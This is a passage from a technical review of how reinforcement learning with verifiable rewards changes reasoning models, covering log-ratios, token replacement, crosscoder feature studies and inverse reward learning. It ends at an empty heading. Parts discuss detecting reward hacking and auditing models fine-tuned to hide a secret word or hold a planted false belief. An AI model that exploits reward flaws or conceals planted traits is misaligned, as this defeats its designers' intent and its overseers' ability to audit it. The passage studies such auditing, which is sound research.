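The most direct test would be to train two copies of the same base model, one with true rewards and one with random rewards, and keep everything else the same, including the prompts and their order, the number of steps, the clipping limits and any penalty. The base model would then write several correct and several wrong responses to each of a set of new problems. For each trained copy, researchers would compute the log-ratio of every response and its AUROC for correctness among responses to the same problem. Because both copies share a base model and a set of responses, any difference in AUROC comes from training.

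Scores of 0.80 for the true-reward copy and 0.50 for the random-reward copy would strongly support the reward reading. If the scores were 0.80 and 0.75, most of the predictive power would come from what training amplifies regardless of the reward. Because the OLMo runs varied so much, each condition would need many seeds, and the researchers should not select runs by accuracy.

Unlike a verifier's rewards, coin flips also produce updates on problems that the model always or never solves. Shuffling the verifier's rewards within each group would avoid this. Each group would keep the same mix of advantages, but the shuffled rewards would carry no information about which response had earned which reward. They would still carry some information about each problem's difficulty, so both controls would be useful. The copy trained on true rewards would probably move further from the base model, since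 its updates point in a more consistent direction, so the comparison should also include checkpoints at similar KL divergence.

The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends spurious-reward baselines as diagnostic controls for training methods. It is unclear whether anyone has used one to test log-ratios. Shao and colleagues compare their runs by accuracy and use of code, and Mao and colleagues compare theirs mainly by accuracy. The OLMo study comes closest to the twin-run design, with true and random rewards on the same checkpoints and problems. However, only the random-reward runs in that comparison included a term, with a coefficient of 0.01, that lowered the probability of whatever tokens the model had sampled. Log-ratios computed from those models would therefore not isolate the effect of the reward.

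## Token-level shifts in DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and UniReason models

Researchers have mostly used log-ratios in reasoning models to find the tokens responsible for the trained model's higher accuracy. Log-ratios do this well, even in a model trained with no reference penalty. However, they are not a measure of reward, because their size also depends on how unsure the base model was and how long training lasted.

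### Two tails

In *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026), Huang, Meng and colleagues of Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared three trained models with their base models by computing the log-ratio of every token in answers to the 2024 AIME problems. Each model generated 32 answers to every problem. DAPO-Qwen-32B was trained from Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B from the same base model with PPO, and UniReason-14B from Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO.

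Most log-ratios were close to zero. The rest formed a tail of positive values in text from the trained models and a tail of negative values in text from the base models. Histograms of entropy and KL divergence looked nearly the same whichever model had written the text.

The two tails are weaker evidence than they seem. Because KL divergence is never negative, log-ratios must average zero or more over the trained model's samples and zero or less over the base model's. Any two different models would produce this pattern, including a base model and a copy trained on random rewards.

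*Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far training shifted a model's predictions at each token position, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the DAPO model and more than 98% for SimpleRL, a GRPO model with the same base. Supervised fine-tuning of that base changed far more positions. Training without a reference penalty can therefore leave a model nearly unchanged at most positions. The gap between 83% and 98% does not measure the effect of the penalty, because the two recipes differ in several ways. A closer comparison used two DAPO runs on a 7-billion-parameter model that differed only in their upper clipping limit. The run with the lower limit left more positions unchanged but altered the most affected positions more.

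### Replacing a tenth of the tokens

To find out whether the changed tokens matter, Huang, Meng and colleagues replaced some of the base model's tokens while it was writing. Their procedure repeats three steps:

1. The base model samples a token.
2. If the token's log-ratio is below a threshold, such as −0.5, the trained model samples a replacement.
3. The base model continues from whichever token was kept.

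With that threshold, the procedure replaced 8.8% of tokens in the DAPO pair and reached 52.0% accuracy, compared with 52.6% for the trained model. For UniReason, replacing 5.4% of tokens gave 53.7% accuracy, compared with 54.6% for the trained model. Open-Reasoner-Zero needed a threshold of −0.3, which replaced 10.8% of tokens and matched the trained model's 46.2%.

Other versions replaced tokens where entropy was high or where the KL divergence between the models was high. They also reached the trained model's accuracy, but the KL rule needed more replacements than the log-ratio rule, and the entropy rule needed even more. Random replacement improved accuracy much more slowly.

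Part of the log-ratio's advantage is that it depends on which token the base model picked, which the other two rules ignore. Suppose the base model gives "so" and "wait" a probability of 0.5 each, while the trained model gives them 0.1 and 0.9. Entropy and KL divergence describe the position as a whole, so rules based on them would replace either token. The log-ratio is −1.61 for "so" and +0.59 for "wait", so its rule replaces only "so" and makes half as many replacements. The final text then has "wait" 95% of the time, compared with 90% if the trained model had written it alone.

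Meng, Huang and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. Inserting a similarly small number of the base model's token choices into the trained model's text lowered accuracy to the base model's level. Together, the experiments are good evidence that a small share of tokens causes most of the difference in accuracy.

The replacement results are not evidence that the verifier rewarded those tokens. With enough replacements, all the text comes from the trained model, so the procedure would eventually match the accuracy of any trained model, whatever its reward. It would presumably work on the Qwen model that Shao and colleagues trained on random rewards, where one of the most useful replacements might be an opening that leads to Python code.

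### Where the gradients are large

Huang, Meng and colleagues explain the sparsity with a lemma about the size of each update. Suppose the policy samples a token with probability p, and clipping does not affect it. Let w be its advantage times its probability ratio, the quantity that clipping limits. The gradient on the sampled token's logit is w(1 − p), and the gradient on every other token's logit is −w times that token's probability. The other probabilities sum to 1 − p, so the absolute values add up to

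2 · |w| · (1 − p)

When w is 1, a token with probability 0.99 produces a total gradient of 0.02, and a token with probability 0.1 produces 1.8. In an intermediate DAPO step, low-probability tokens produced most of the total gradient, even though the policy rarely sampled them.

The lemma describes a token that the policy has already sampled. Averaged over samples, a very rare token still gains little. Take a position with two possible tokens, where the first always leads to a correct answer and the second never does. One step of plain gradient ascent raises the first token's log-probability by an average of 2p(1 − p)², in units of the learning rate:

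| Probability of the better token | Gradient when sampled (w = 1) | Average rise in its log-probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.98 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.250 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The difference in reward between the two tokens is the same in every row, but the log-ratio after one step varies more than a thousandfold. An auditor who read these log-ratios as rewards would conclude that the choice at 0.5 mattered far more than the one at 0.99. Large log-ratios therefore partly show where the base model was undecided.

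The gradient's size also does not depend on whether the advantage is positive or negative, so random rewards would concentrate updates on the same positions. A verifier adds a consistent direction. A token's updates tend to add up if it appears more often in correct responses than in wrong ones, and mostly cancel otherwise.

The trained models partly fit this account. Tokens with the highest log-ratios had low probabilities under both the base and trained models, though training had raised those probabilities substantially. But Meng, Huang and colleagues found that DAPO training also changed some positions where the base model had been confident, which uncertainty alone does not explain.

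Huang, Meng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO while excluding unlikely tokens from the sampled responses. Final accuracy fell substantially when they kept only the most likely tokens that together made up 95% of the probability. So unlikely tokens seem necessary for learning, although the filter also limits how many different solutions the model can try.

Another run did the opposite and gave unlikely tokens extra weight, multiplying each token's advantage by 1 + 0.2(1 − p). Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 42.1% to 43.8%. This weighting would change the final model's log-ratios even though the verifier was the same.

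### Extrapolating along the log-ratio

If the log-ratio points from the base model towards a better one, moving further in the same direction might improve the model again. Huang, Meng and colleagues tested this by setting

log p′(token) = log p(token) + γ · log-ratio(token) + constant

where p is the trained model's probability and the constant makes the new probabilities sum to 1. They used this distribution in place of the trained model in the replacement procedure, with γ at 0.05 or 0.1 and five thresholds for each model. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 in per cent.

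| Model | Trained model | Replacement only, mean of 5 settings | Extrapolation, best of 10 settings | Extrapolation, mean of 10 settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 52.6 | 52.0 | 55.4 | 53.9 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 46.2 | 44.2 | 47.5 | 45.8 |
| UniReason | 54.6 | 53.5 | 55.8 | 54.3 |

Extrapolation usually beats plain replacement. The published comparison with the trained models uses the best setting for each model, but only DAPO's mean across settings is above the trained model's score. Each score comes from 960 answers, so its sampling error could be as large as 1.6 points. Applying extrapolation to 5.2% of the trained DAPO model's own tokens raised its accuracy from 52.5% to 55.3%, which gives the DAPO result some further support.

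This kind of improvement fits more than one reading of the log-ratio. If training had converged under a reference penalty with coefficient β, extrapolating the whole response's log-ratio would give the optimum for a weaker penalty, β/(1 + γ). If training had only sharpened the base model by raising its distribution to the fourth power, extrapolating with γ = 0.1 would raise the power to 4.3. That would also improve accuracy on prompts where the base model's most common answer is correct.

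Huang, Meng and colleagues prove that some amount of extrapolation increases the expected reward unless all responses have the same reward. They assume that each response has its own logit and that the update adds a multiple of each response's advantage to its logit. This update is exact mirror descent, in which log-ratios already rank responses by reward, so the theorem cannot show that DAPO's log-ratios do.

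### Distance and training time

On the distance reading, log-ratios should grow as training continues. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how regular this growth is in *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*. They took the base model's solutions to AIME 2024 problems and computed each token's log-probability at successive checkpoints. They fitted a straight line to each token's log-probability over time, and did the same for individual weights. The training settings they list include no KL loss, though some checkpoints came from other projects.

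Across 12 reinforcement-learning runs, the median R² was between 0.73 and 0.84 for tokens and between 0.73 and 0.87 for weights. A supervised run on Qwen2.5-1.5B had an R² of 0.34 for tokens and 0.43 for weights. The reinforcement-learning runs are well above the baseline of a random walk with no trend, which has an average R² of about 0.44 when fitted against time.

When log-ratios change steadily during training, the KL divergence from the base model grows with the square of training time, as long as the changes are small. Suppose two tokens start out equally likely, and the difference between their log-ratios widens steadily. The divergence is 0.005 when the difference reaches 0.2, and 0.020 after twice as many steps, when the difference is 0.4. Estimating the divergence from the average log-ratio requires samples from the trained policy, without restricting them to the most likely tokens.

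The steady growth of log-ratios during training supports interpreting their size as a measure of how far the model has moved from its reference. If they grew exactly in proportion to the number of steps, they would be twice as large at step 1,000 as at step 500, even with the same verifier. Their relative sizes would not change, so the direction of the shift would be visible early in training.

Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the straight trajectories to noisy rewards. When an answer is correct, every token in the response gets credit, including those in bad steps, and over many updates only the most common patterns remain. Adding random sign changes to supervised training raised the median R² for weights from 0.43 to 0.58. The trajectories stayed nearly as straight when plain gradient descent replaced the Adam-type optimiser, and when the learning rate was ten times higher.

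They also prove that, for small changes and without clipping, the GRPO gradient stays close to a fixed direction, which is the average gradient of the log-probabilities of successful responses at the base model. To first order, the log-ratio of any response then depends on how closely its gradient resembles this average. A wrong response that shares the format and opening of typical successes could therefore have a higher log-ratio than an unusual correct one. The approximation only holds while log-ratios are small, and those of long responses can reach the hundreds, so the theorem doesn't show that log-ratios behave this way in a finished model.

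The weights change even more simply. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, saved checkpoints of three models at each of 500 GRPO steps. For each weight matrix, they found the single direction that best described its changes over training. Movement along that direction was almost perfectly linear, with R² above 0.98 for most matrices. Extrapolating from the first 15% of training gave Qwen3-4B-Base 85.6% accuracy on MATH, compared with 85.5% after full training. They describe their GRPO objective as including a KL penalty, so the linearity does not depend on leaving the penalty out.

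*On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that movement in such directions correlates strongly with reasoning accuracy. But both increase during training, and almost any quantity with a steady trend would correlate with accuracy.

Extrapolating outputs over long stretches was less reliable. When Wei and colleagues extended the logits instead of the weights, Qwen3-4B-Base reached only 79.2%. But Wang, Liu and colleagues raised an ordinary run's average over four benchmarks from 44.8% to 46.7% by extrapolating its logits. They suggest that extrapolation avoids damage late in training, and observed that the weights stop changing linearly near entropy collapse. Extending the weights too far also reduced accuracy. With checkpoints from steps 0 and 300, AIME 2024 accuracy peaked at a projected step of about 900.

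### Reproducing the gains at uncertain positions

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) first compared four trained models with their base models. Each trained model's first choice differed from its base model's at 1.0% to 4.1% of positions. At these positions, the trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's top five, and the base model's entropy was 8 to 13 times higher than elsewhere. If these few uncertain positions account for the gains from training, a method that uses much less compute might find the same improvements.

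Replacing the base model's first choice with the trained model's wherever the two differed reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. This was guaranteed, because always taking the trained model's first choice produces the trained model's text. A more informative test used the trained model's choice only where the base model's entropy was above a threshold. This fully restored the trained accuracy for one of the four pairs, came close for another and helped substantially for the other two. Entropy can therefore locate many useful positions without a log-ratio, but it doesn't identify the right token to use there.

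Their method, ReasonMaxxer, learns those choices from whether solutions are correct. The base model writes 20 solutions to each of 150 mathematics problems, and the method keeps 50 problems that have both correct and wrong solutions. At high-entropy positions, training makes tokens from correct solutions more likely and tokens from wrong ones less likely. Everywhere else, a KL term keeps the model close to the base. Training updates only small matrices added to the frozen base weights.

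| Base model | Before training | SimpleRL-Zoo | Open-Reasoner-Zero | ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2 | 28.7 | 24.6 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1 | 41.0 | 48.5 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3 | 40.9 | 43.6 | 44.0 |

These are average accuracies in per cent over six benchmarks. Akgül and colleagues estimate that training the 7-billion-parameter model costs $5, compared with $600 for SimpleRL-Zoo and $6,300 for Open-Reasoner-Zero.

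Wrong solutions were an important part of the signal. Training the smallest model on correct solutions alone raised its Math-500 accuracy from 29.8% to 39.8%, while the full method reached 50.2%. Repeating the procedure with shuffled correctness labels would show how much of the gain depends on correctness. Similar accuracy also doesn't imply similar log-ratios, since ReasonMaxxer, unlike DAPO, explicitly keeps most positions near the base model.

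### Adding a small model's log-ratio to a larger model

A log-ratio can also improve a model that had no part in the training. Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *RAST*, used three models to choose each token:

new logits = large base model's logits + λ · (small trained model's logits − small base model's logits)

The difference in brackets is the small pair's log-ratio, up to a constant that has no effect on the final probabilities. With λ = 1 and Qwen2.5-32B as the large model, the results in per cent were:

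| Source of the added log-ratio | Math-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| 1.5-billion-parameter pair | 73.7 | 12.5 |
| 7-billion-parameter pair | 79.0 | 16.4 |
| 14-billion-parameter pair | 80.7 | 18.3 |
| None (32B model trained directly) | 81.3 | 27.6 |

Over six benchmarks, the 14-billion-parameter pair recovered an average of 85% of the gain from training the large model directly. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the untrained model used greedy decoding and the others sampled their answers. Transfer worked better when the two sizes' log-ratios had higher cosine similarity, which suggests that reinforcement learning changes models of different sizes in much the same way.

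The common element need not be a reward, because a log-ratio can steer another model well without containing one. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula in a method called ThinkLogit. Its main small model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, ProRL's starting model, whose own training used supervised imitation and no reward. Applying this model's log-ratio to Qwen2.5-32B raised the larger model's score from 14.6% to 22.5% on AIME 2024 and from 48.3% to 54.1% on a coding benchmark. The larger model also began to backtrack and check its work more often.

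The log-ratios of small models trained by reinforcement learning improved AIME scores less, by 1.7 to 2.9 points. With only eight answers per problem, the sampling error of each score could reach 3.2 points. The starting models also differed, so these results do not show that imitation transfers better than reinforcement learning.

Successful steering shows that the log-ratio includes changes that help a model solve problems. If the small model learned from a verifier, rewards for correct answers are a likely source of those changes, but sharpening and useful habits could also contribute. A small Qwen model trained with coin-flip rewards would make a good control. If adding its log-ratio to a larger Qwen model also raised accuracy, for example by making it write Python more often, the improvement could not have come from a reward for correctness.

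## Comparing internal features of base and reasoning models

Log-ratios show which tokens training made more likely, but not what changed inside the model. To find out, several research groups have broken down the activity of base and trained models into features, which are internal patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as an equation or an expression of doubt. They have found features that control hesitation, tool calls and the length of reasoning. These findings are less informative about reward, partly because many of the models learned without any reward, by imitating another model's outputs.

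### How a crosscoder compares two models

As a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A sparse crosscoder describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary of features:

1. Both models read the same text, and researchers record their activations for each token, usually at one middle layer.
2. An encoder combines the two sets of activations into a single list of feature strengths, most of them zero for any given token.
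3. Two decoders, one per model, rebuild each model's activations from that list. A feature therefore has one strength but two directions, one in each model.
4. Training adjusts the encoder and decoders to rebuild the activations accurately while using few features at a time.

For either model, the rebuilt activations are

constant + sum over features of (strength × the feature's direction in that model)

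If a feature helps to rebuild only one model's activations, its direction in the other model should shrink towards zero. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, measure this with

specificity = length in trained model / (length in trained model + length in base model)

A feature that both models use equally scores 0.5, and one that only the trained model uses scores 1. If a feature's length is 3 in the trained model and 1 in the base model, it scores 0.75.

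Researchers interpret a feature by reading the passages where it is strongest. To test what it does, they set its strength to zero (ablation) or add its direction to the model's activations as the model writes (steering).

### False model-specific features

A specificity of 1 doesn't prove that the base model lacks the feature. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the base and chat versions of Google's small Gemma 2 model. The original kind of crosscoder limits the number of active features by penalizing each feature's strength times the combined length of its two directions. This penalty causes two kinds of error.

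Complete shrinkage is one way a crosscoder can make a shared feature look specific to the trained model. Suppose a feature with strength 1 contributes a vector of length 1 to the trained model's activations and 0.3 to the base model's. Its true specificity is 1/1.3, or about 0.77. With squared error and a penalty of 0.6 per unit of length, the best base length is the d that minimises (0.3 − d)² + 0.6d, which is zero, while the trained model's length only falls to 0.7. The crosscoder therefore gives the feature a specificity of 1, although the base model uses it too.

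The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in the two models. The penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones, so training does not favor the shared one.

Minder and colleagues detect both errors by checking how well a feature's direction in the chat model explains the base model's activations. Most of the 3,176 features that appeared to exist only in the chat model failed this check. A crosscoder that drops the penalty and instead uses BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of text, largely avoided the problem. Minder and colleagues report similar effects in models trained by reinforcement learning, including ProRL.

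The crosscoder studies of R1-distilled models and the comparison of supervised and reinforcement learning, described below, all used the original penalty, so their counts of model-specific features are probably too high. Their ablation and steering results don't depend on those counts. Even the BatchTopK version can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has become active in new situations.

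### Small changes that crosscoders miss

Crosscoders can also overlook a small or rare change that has a large effect on behaviour, because features that both models use often reduce reconstruction error the most. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve part of the dictionary for each model. In a synthetic test where 102 of 2,048 concepts belonged to only one model, their version recovered more of these concepts than a standard crosscoder did, usually with more false positives. They consider the extra false positives worth accepting in a safety audit, where missing a feature is the worse mistake.

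*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that the two models don't share, and adds a training term that makes those features predict the difference between the models' activations. It also trains partly on answers that the two models generated, because the effects of fine-tuning are easier to see in them.

Researchers tested the method on ten models, each fine-tuned to have a narrow trait, such as a false belief about baking or a habit of hiding a secret word. It found a feature that controlled the trait in all ten. A crosscoder with designated shared features succeeded on six, and two BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four each. In a comparison of a model with an identical copy, every specificity score fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method doesn't seem to find differences where none exist.

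None of the ten models learned to reason from a verifier's rewards. The method might still suit models that did, since reinforcement learning often leaves most token predictions nearly unchanged. For the same reason, a standard crosscoder's failure to find new features in a reasoning model is weak evidence that there are none.

### Hesitation features in distilled models

Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, model the change in each layer's calculation instead of comparing activations. A layer has two main parts: attention, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A transcoder adapter is a small network of sparse features that runs alongside the base model's feed-forward network:

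trained network's output ≈ base network's output + sum over features of (strength × direction)

Everything else, including attention, comes from the trained model. Training changes only the adapters, to make the combined model match the trained model's activations and next-token predictions. Every adapter feature is by construction part of the change from the base model to the trained model, so no specificity score is needed. But adapters can't explain changes to attention, and a feature may reflect only a slight rescaling of something the base model already computed.

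Adapters for two pairs of models were trained on 50,000 reasoning transcripts from QwQ-32B. One pair was Qwen2.5-Math-7B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a distilled model that learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The other was Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, which was trained with both supervised learning on reasoning examples and reinforcement learning. The detailed feature studies cover only the distilled model.

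According to a language-model judge, 48% of the distilled model's roughly 229,000 adapter features concerned general language, 37% technical content, and only 9% typical reasoning behaviour such as self-correction. Hesitation depended on 5,623 features, or 2.5%. Most of these promote words like "wait" and "hmm", while the rest respond to formatting tokens in the prompt. Removing them from the adapters had large effects:

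- "Wait" fell from 5.5 to 0.5 occurrences per 1,000 tokens.
- Responses became about half as long.
- Accuracy held steady on three of four benchmarks and fell from 26% to 20% on AIME 2025.

Changing 50,000 random features had a smaller effect. Suppressing the hesitation features in the distilled model itself also shortened its responses, but accuracy fell somewhat more.

Hu, Ward and colleagues also traced what led to one "Wait" after a correct answer of 70. The number 70 contributed little to the "Wait", and none of the adapter features involved seemed to check the answer or express uncertainty. They conclude that the changes from fine-tuning trigger hesitation by reflex, although the base model's networks might do some checking.

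In *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained a crosscoder on another distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, and its base. They estimated how much each of 32,768 features changed the probability of "wait", then examined the 50 that raised it most and the 50 that lowered it most. Steering with some of these features made the model start again, express uncertainty or wrap up.

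They steered with four of the features on 100 Math-500 problems, where accuracy without steering was 81%. Steering with three features that suppress "wait" left accuracy at 79% to 84%, within sampling error, and made the typical response 21% to 39% longer. Steering with one that promotes "wait" cut accuracy to 61% and made the typical response 45% longer. The extra reasoning text didn't clearly raise accuracy in any of the four cases, though steering this strongly may also disrupt the model.

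Baek and Tegmark studied three distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. They trained crosscoders on 200 million tokens of mostly DeepSeek-R1 reasoning and 200 million of general text. When they removed features that were often active on words like "Wait" and "Therefore" and had a specificity above 0.5, the distilled models became much less likely to produce those words, while the base models hardly changed. Steering with one feature could make a distilled model check "What is 5-1?" repeatedly, and another made it answer quickly.

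All of these models were distilled without rewards. They learned to hesitate from DeepSeek-R1's transcripts, so their features are at best indirect evidence about what R1's own training rewarded. ProRL started from the smallest of Baek and Tegmark's models. An auditor who compared ProRL with the original Qwen model might therefore attribute hesitation features to NVIDIA's rewards when they were present before ProRL's training began.

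### Features in models trained by reinforcement learning

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant comparison, because the researchers used GRPO with the KL coefficient set to zero. They trained two copies each of Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B on the same 47,000 mathematics problems. They trained one copy with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, and the other to imitate correct solutions from a larger Qwen model. They then used crosscoders to compare each copy with its base model.

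Imitation produced many features with a specificity above 0.8, while reinforcement learning produced few near either extreme. Both copies went through the same analysis, so the difference is informative even if the individual counts are inflated. Part of the difference could still come from the crosscoder's difficulty in detecting small changes.

Shi and colleagues also found that the 50 most specific features barely overlapped from one reinforcement-learning checkpoint to the next, and concluded that training kept reorganising the features. This conclusion is less convincing because they trained a separate crosscoder for each checkpoint and, as they note, features from separately trained crosscoders need not correspond. If few features are clearly specific to the trained model, small random differences could also determine which ones make the top 50.

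They then looked for features behind the trained models' gains on non-mathematical questions. Using questions that only the trained model answered correctly, they selected features that were more active in the trained model than in the base model across five benchmarks. They found 50 such features for the 4-billion-parameter model and 16 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, and amplifying them in the base models corrected the base models' answers to 13% to 56% of them.

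These tests are weaker than they look because the trained model starts with every question right and the base model with every question wrong. Any disturbance can therefore only lower the trained model's score and raise the base model's. On LogiQA, a four-option benchmark not used to select the features, amplification corrected 23% and 24% of the base model's answers, close to the 25% it would get right by guessing. Amplifying the same number of random features would show how much of the effect comes from disturbance alone.

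The features may also have more to do with answering multiple-choice questions than with reasoning. Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1% on CommonsenseQA, about what guessing among five options would give, and its RL-trained copy scored 50.5%. The mathematics training may have taught the model to give usable answers, since it seems unlikely to have taught the model that much common sense.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, argue that looking for new features misses the main effect of reinforcement learning. They think it mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps that the base model can already perform. They tested this by rebuilding the trained model's behaviour from the base model:

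1. They sorted the trained model's sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of reasoning step, such as checking a result or backtracking.
2. For each kind, they learned a direction that pushes the base model towards the trained model's next token.
3. The base model then wrote the solution, and wherever the two models disagreed about the next token, the trained model's activations determined which direction to add.

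Steering only 5% to 12% of tokens recovered about 76% of the accuracy gap between base and trained models for four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, which were trained with reinforcement learning. Steering recovered 11% of the gap for four distilled models and about 20% for QwQ-32B.

This is good evidence that pushing the base model in a few directions can reproduce most of what reinforcement learning added. But the method uses the trained model at every token, so the result doesn't show that the base model could have decided when to apply each push. Supervised fine-tuning also tends to change many more token choices, which would be harder to reproduce with so few directions, so the gap between 76% and 11% doesn't necessarily mean that distillation adds new reasoning steps.

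The closest match between a feature and a known training goal comes from tool use. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used crosscoders with features reserved for each model to compare Qwen2.5-3B with ToolRL, a version trained by reinforcement learning to write structured tool calls. On 40 prompts, amplifying one feature reserved for ToolRL increased the share of responses that called a listed tool by 65 percentage points. Such features respond to the markers and standard text around tool calls.

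The scoring counted a call to any tool listed in the prompt, whether or not it was needed. In the published example, the unsteered model asks for more details, while the steered model makes up a request from the user and then calls a tool to answer it. So the feature controls the tendency to write tool calls, which isn't the same as using tools well. Replacing ToolRL's activations with the crosscoders' reconstructions also raised ToolRL's score from 19% to 50% on average, so the crosscoders change the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The 65-point result was the best of many settings and wasn't repeated on new prompts.

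### Reward, association and length

A verifier that checks only final answers doesn't directly reward backtracking, but backtracking can still become more common because it helps the model reach correct answers. It can also become more common without helping, since GRPO credits every token in a correct response. Training may also make responses longer for some other reason, which leaves more room for backtracking.

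The opening word "Alright", discussed earlier, is an example of a habit that can spread across a model's responses. Among 16 responses to a problem, Zhang and colleagues found an average of 15.6 different openings from the base model but only 3.2 from its GRPO-trained version. A feature for the stock opening could score high on specificity and completely control the opening when steered, but neither result would show that the verifier favoured that opening.

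Three experiments could help to separate these explanations. In the ideal case, they would give the following results for a backtracking feature:

| Experiment | Backtracking helps | It only accompanies correct answers | It follows from length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppress the feature in the trained model | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds | Accuracy and length hold |
| Retrain with a lower limit on length | Feature still grows | Feature still grows | Feature grows less |
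| Retrain with rewards shuffled within each group | Feature grows less | Feature grows less | Feature grows if responses still lengthen |

The feature studies have run only the first of the three, and for hesitation only on distilled models. Removing the hesitation features from Hu, Ward and colleagues' distilled model halved the length of its responses, which suggests that hesitation causes much of that length. Their results also suggest that most of the hesitation isn't needed for correct answers, except perhaps on the hardest problems. But a habit that a finished model doesn't need might still have earned reward earlier in training, when the model made more mistakes that it could catch.

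The retraining experiments would need models trained by reinforcement learning under different rewards. Shi and colleagues came close by training two copies of a model on the same problems, but one learned from rewards and the other from written solutions, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of the reward.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) uses a simpler design that would be a good starting point. The researchers train small models on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a reward that is 90% accuracy and 10% format. Every 10 steps, they test the model for conversational behaviour on 1,024 new puzzles. The reward has no term for conversation, so any increase in this behaviour must come through accuracy or format, or as a side effect of training. One could complete the other two experiments in the table by repeating the run with shuffled rewards and with a lower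 length limit, and tracking a backtracking feature at each checkpoint.

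## Learning a separate reward model from the difference between two models

Feature studies show what changed inside a model but don't measure how highly training valued a given response. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to estimate that value by inferring a reward from an agent's behaviour. Researchers train a new network on responses from the base and trained models, and interpret the network's output as the reward. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature analysis to find reward flaws that the model learned to exploit. The network's output can reflect how the model's behaviour changed, but if training had no reference penalty, it may not match the reward used.

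### Picking out the trained model's response

For each prompt, Beigi and colleagues sample one response from the trained model and four from the base model. A network with 98 million parameters scores each response, and a softmax turns the five scores into probabilities. Training maximizes the probability assigned to the trained model's response.

Bayes' rule gives the best possible scores. Write p for the trained model's probabilities and q for the base model's. If response i is the trained model's, the probability of drawing this set of responses is p(yᵢ) times q(yⱼ) for each of the others. Dividing by the product of all five q values, which doesn't depend on i, leaves p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ). Therefore

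probability that response i is the trained model's = [p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)] / sum over j of [p(yⱼ)/q(yⱼ)]

The softmax matches these probabilities when each score equals the log-ratio plus a constant for the prompt. In the three-response example with a reference penalty and β = 1, p/q is 0.54 for the wrong response W and 1.46 for the correct response A. If one model wrote W and the other wrote A, there is a 73% chance that A came from the trained model. The softmax gives that probability when the scores differ by 1, which is also the true difference in reward.

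Beigi and colleagues reach this result by assuming the trained model is the tilted posterior. Bayes' rule doesn't require that assumption, which matters only for interpreting the score as a reward. Their derivation also drops β partway through, so the score estimates the reward divided by β.

### What a separate network adds

An auditor who has both models' probabilities can calculate the log-ratio directly. The network needs only samples, so it would also work on models that return text without probabilities.

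The separate reward model also smooths the log-ratio, because a network with limited capacity tends to give similar scores to similar responses. This could correct some errors. For example, if a policy has collapsed on A, the log-ratio of B, the other correct response, is −∞, but a network that represents A and B similarly might score both highly. B's higher score would come from the assumption that similar responses earn similar rewards, not from evidence about how training treated B, because samples from the two models contain no information about the reward beyond what p and q already contain.

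The third advantage is that we can break the score into features. Beigi and colleagues train a sparse autoencoder, the single-model counterpart of a crosscoder, on the network's last layer, so that each feature adds a known amount to the score. To find features linked to reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a reward without doing what its designers wanted), they use 100 to 500 labelled examples of it. They flag a feature if its average contribution on those examples is positive and more than two standard deviations above its usual level. Someone must therefore have recognised the hacking before this method can be used.

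The trained model's response can also be too easy to pick out. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a classifier distinguished the outputs of Qwen2.5-7B's base and instruction-tuned versions with 96.8% accuracy. Once the network scores the trained model's response 10 points higher than the other response, the loss is only 0.00005. The true log-ratio difference can be several hundred for long reasoning, but raising the score difference to match it would barely reduce the loss further. The network could therefore learn to detect an obvious habit, such as opening with "Alright", and learn little about the quality of the reasoning.

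### Results with known rewards

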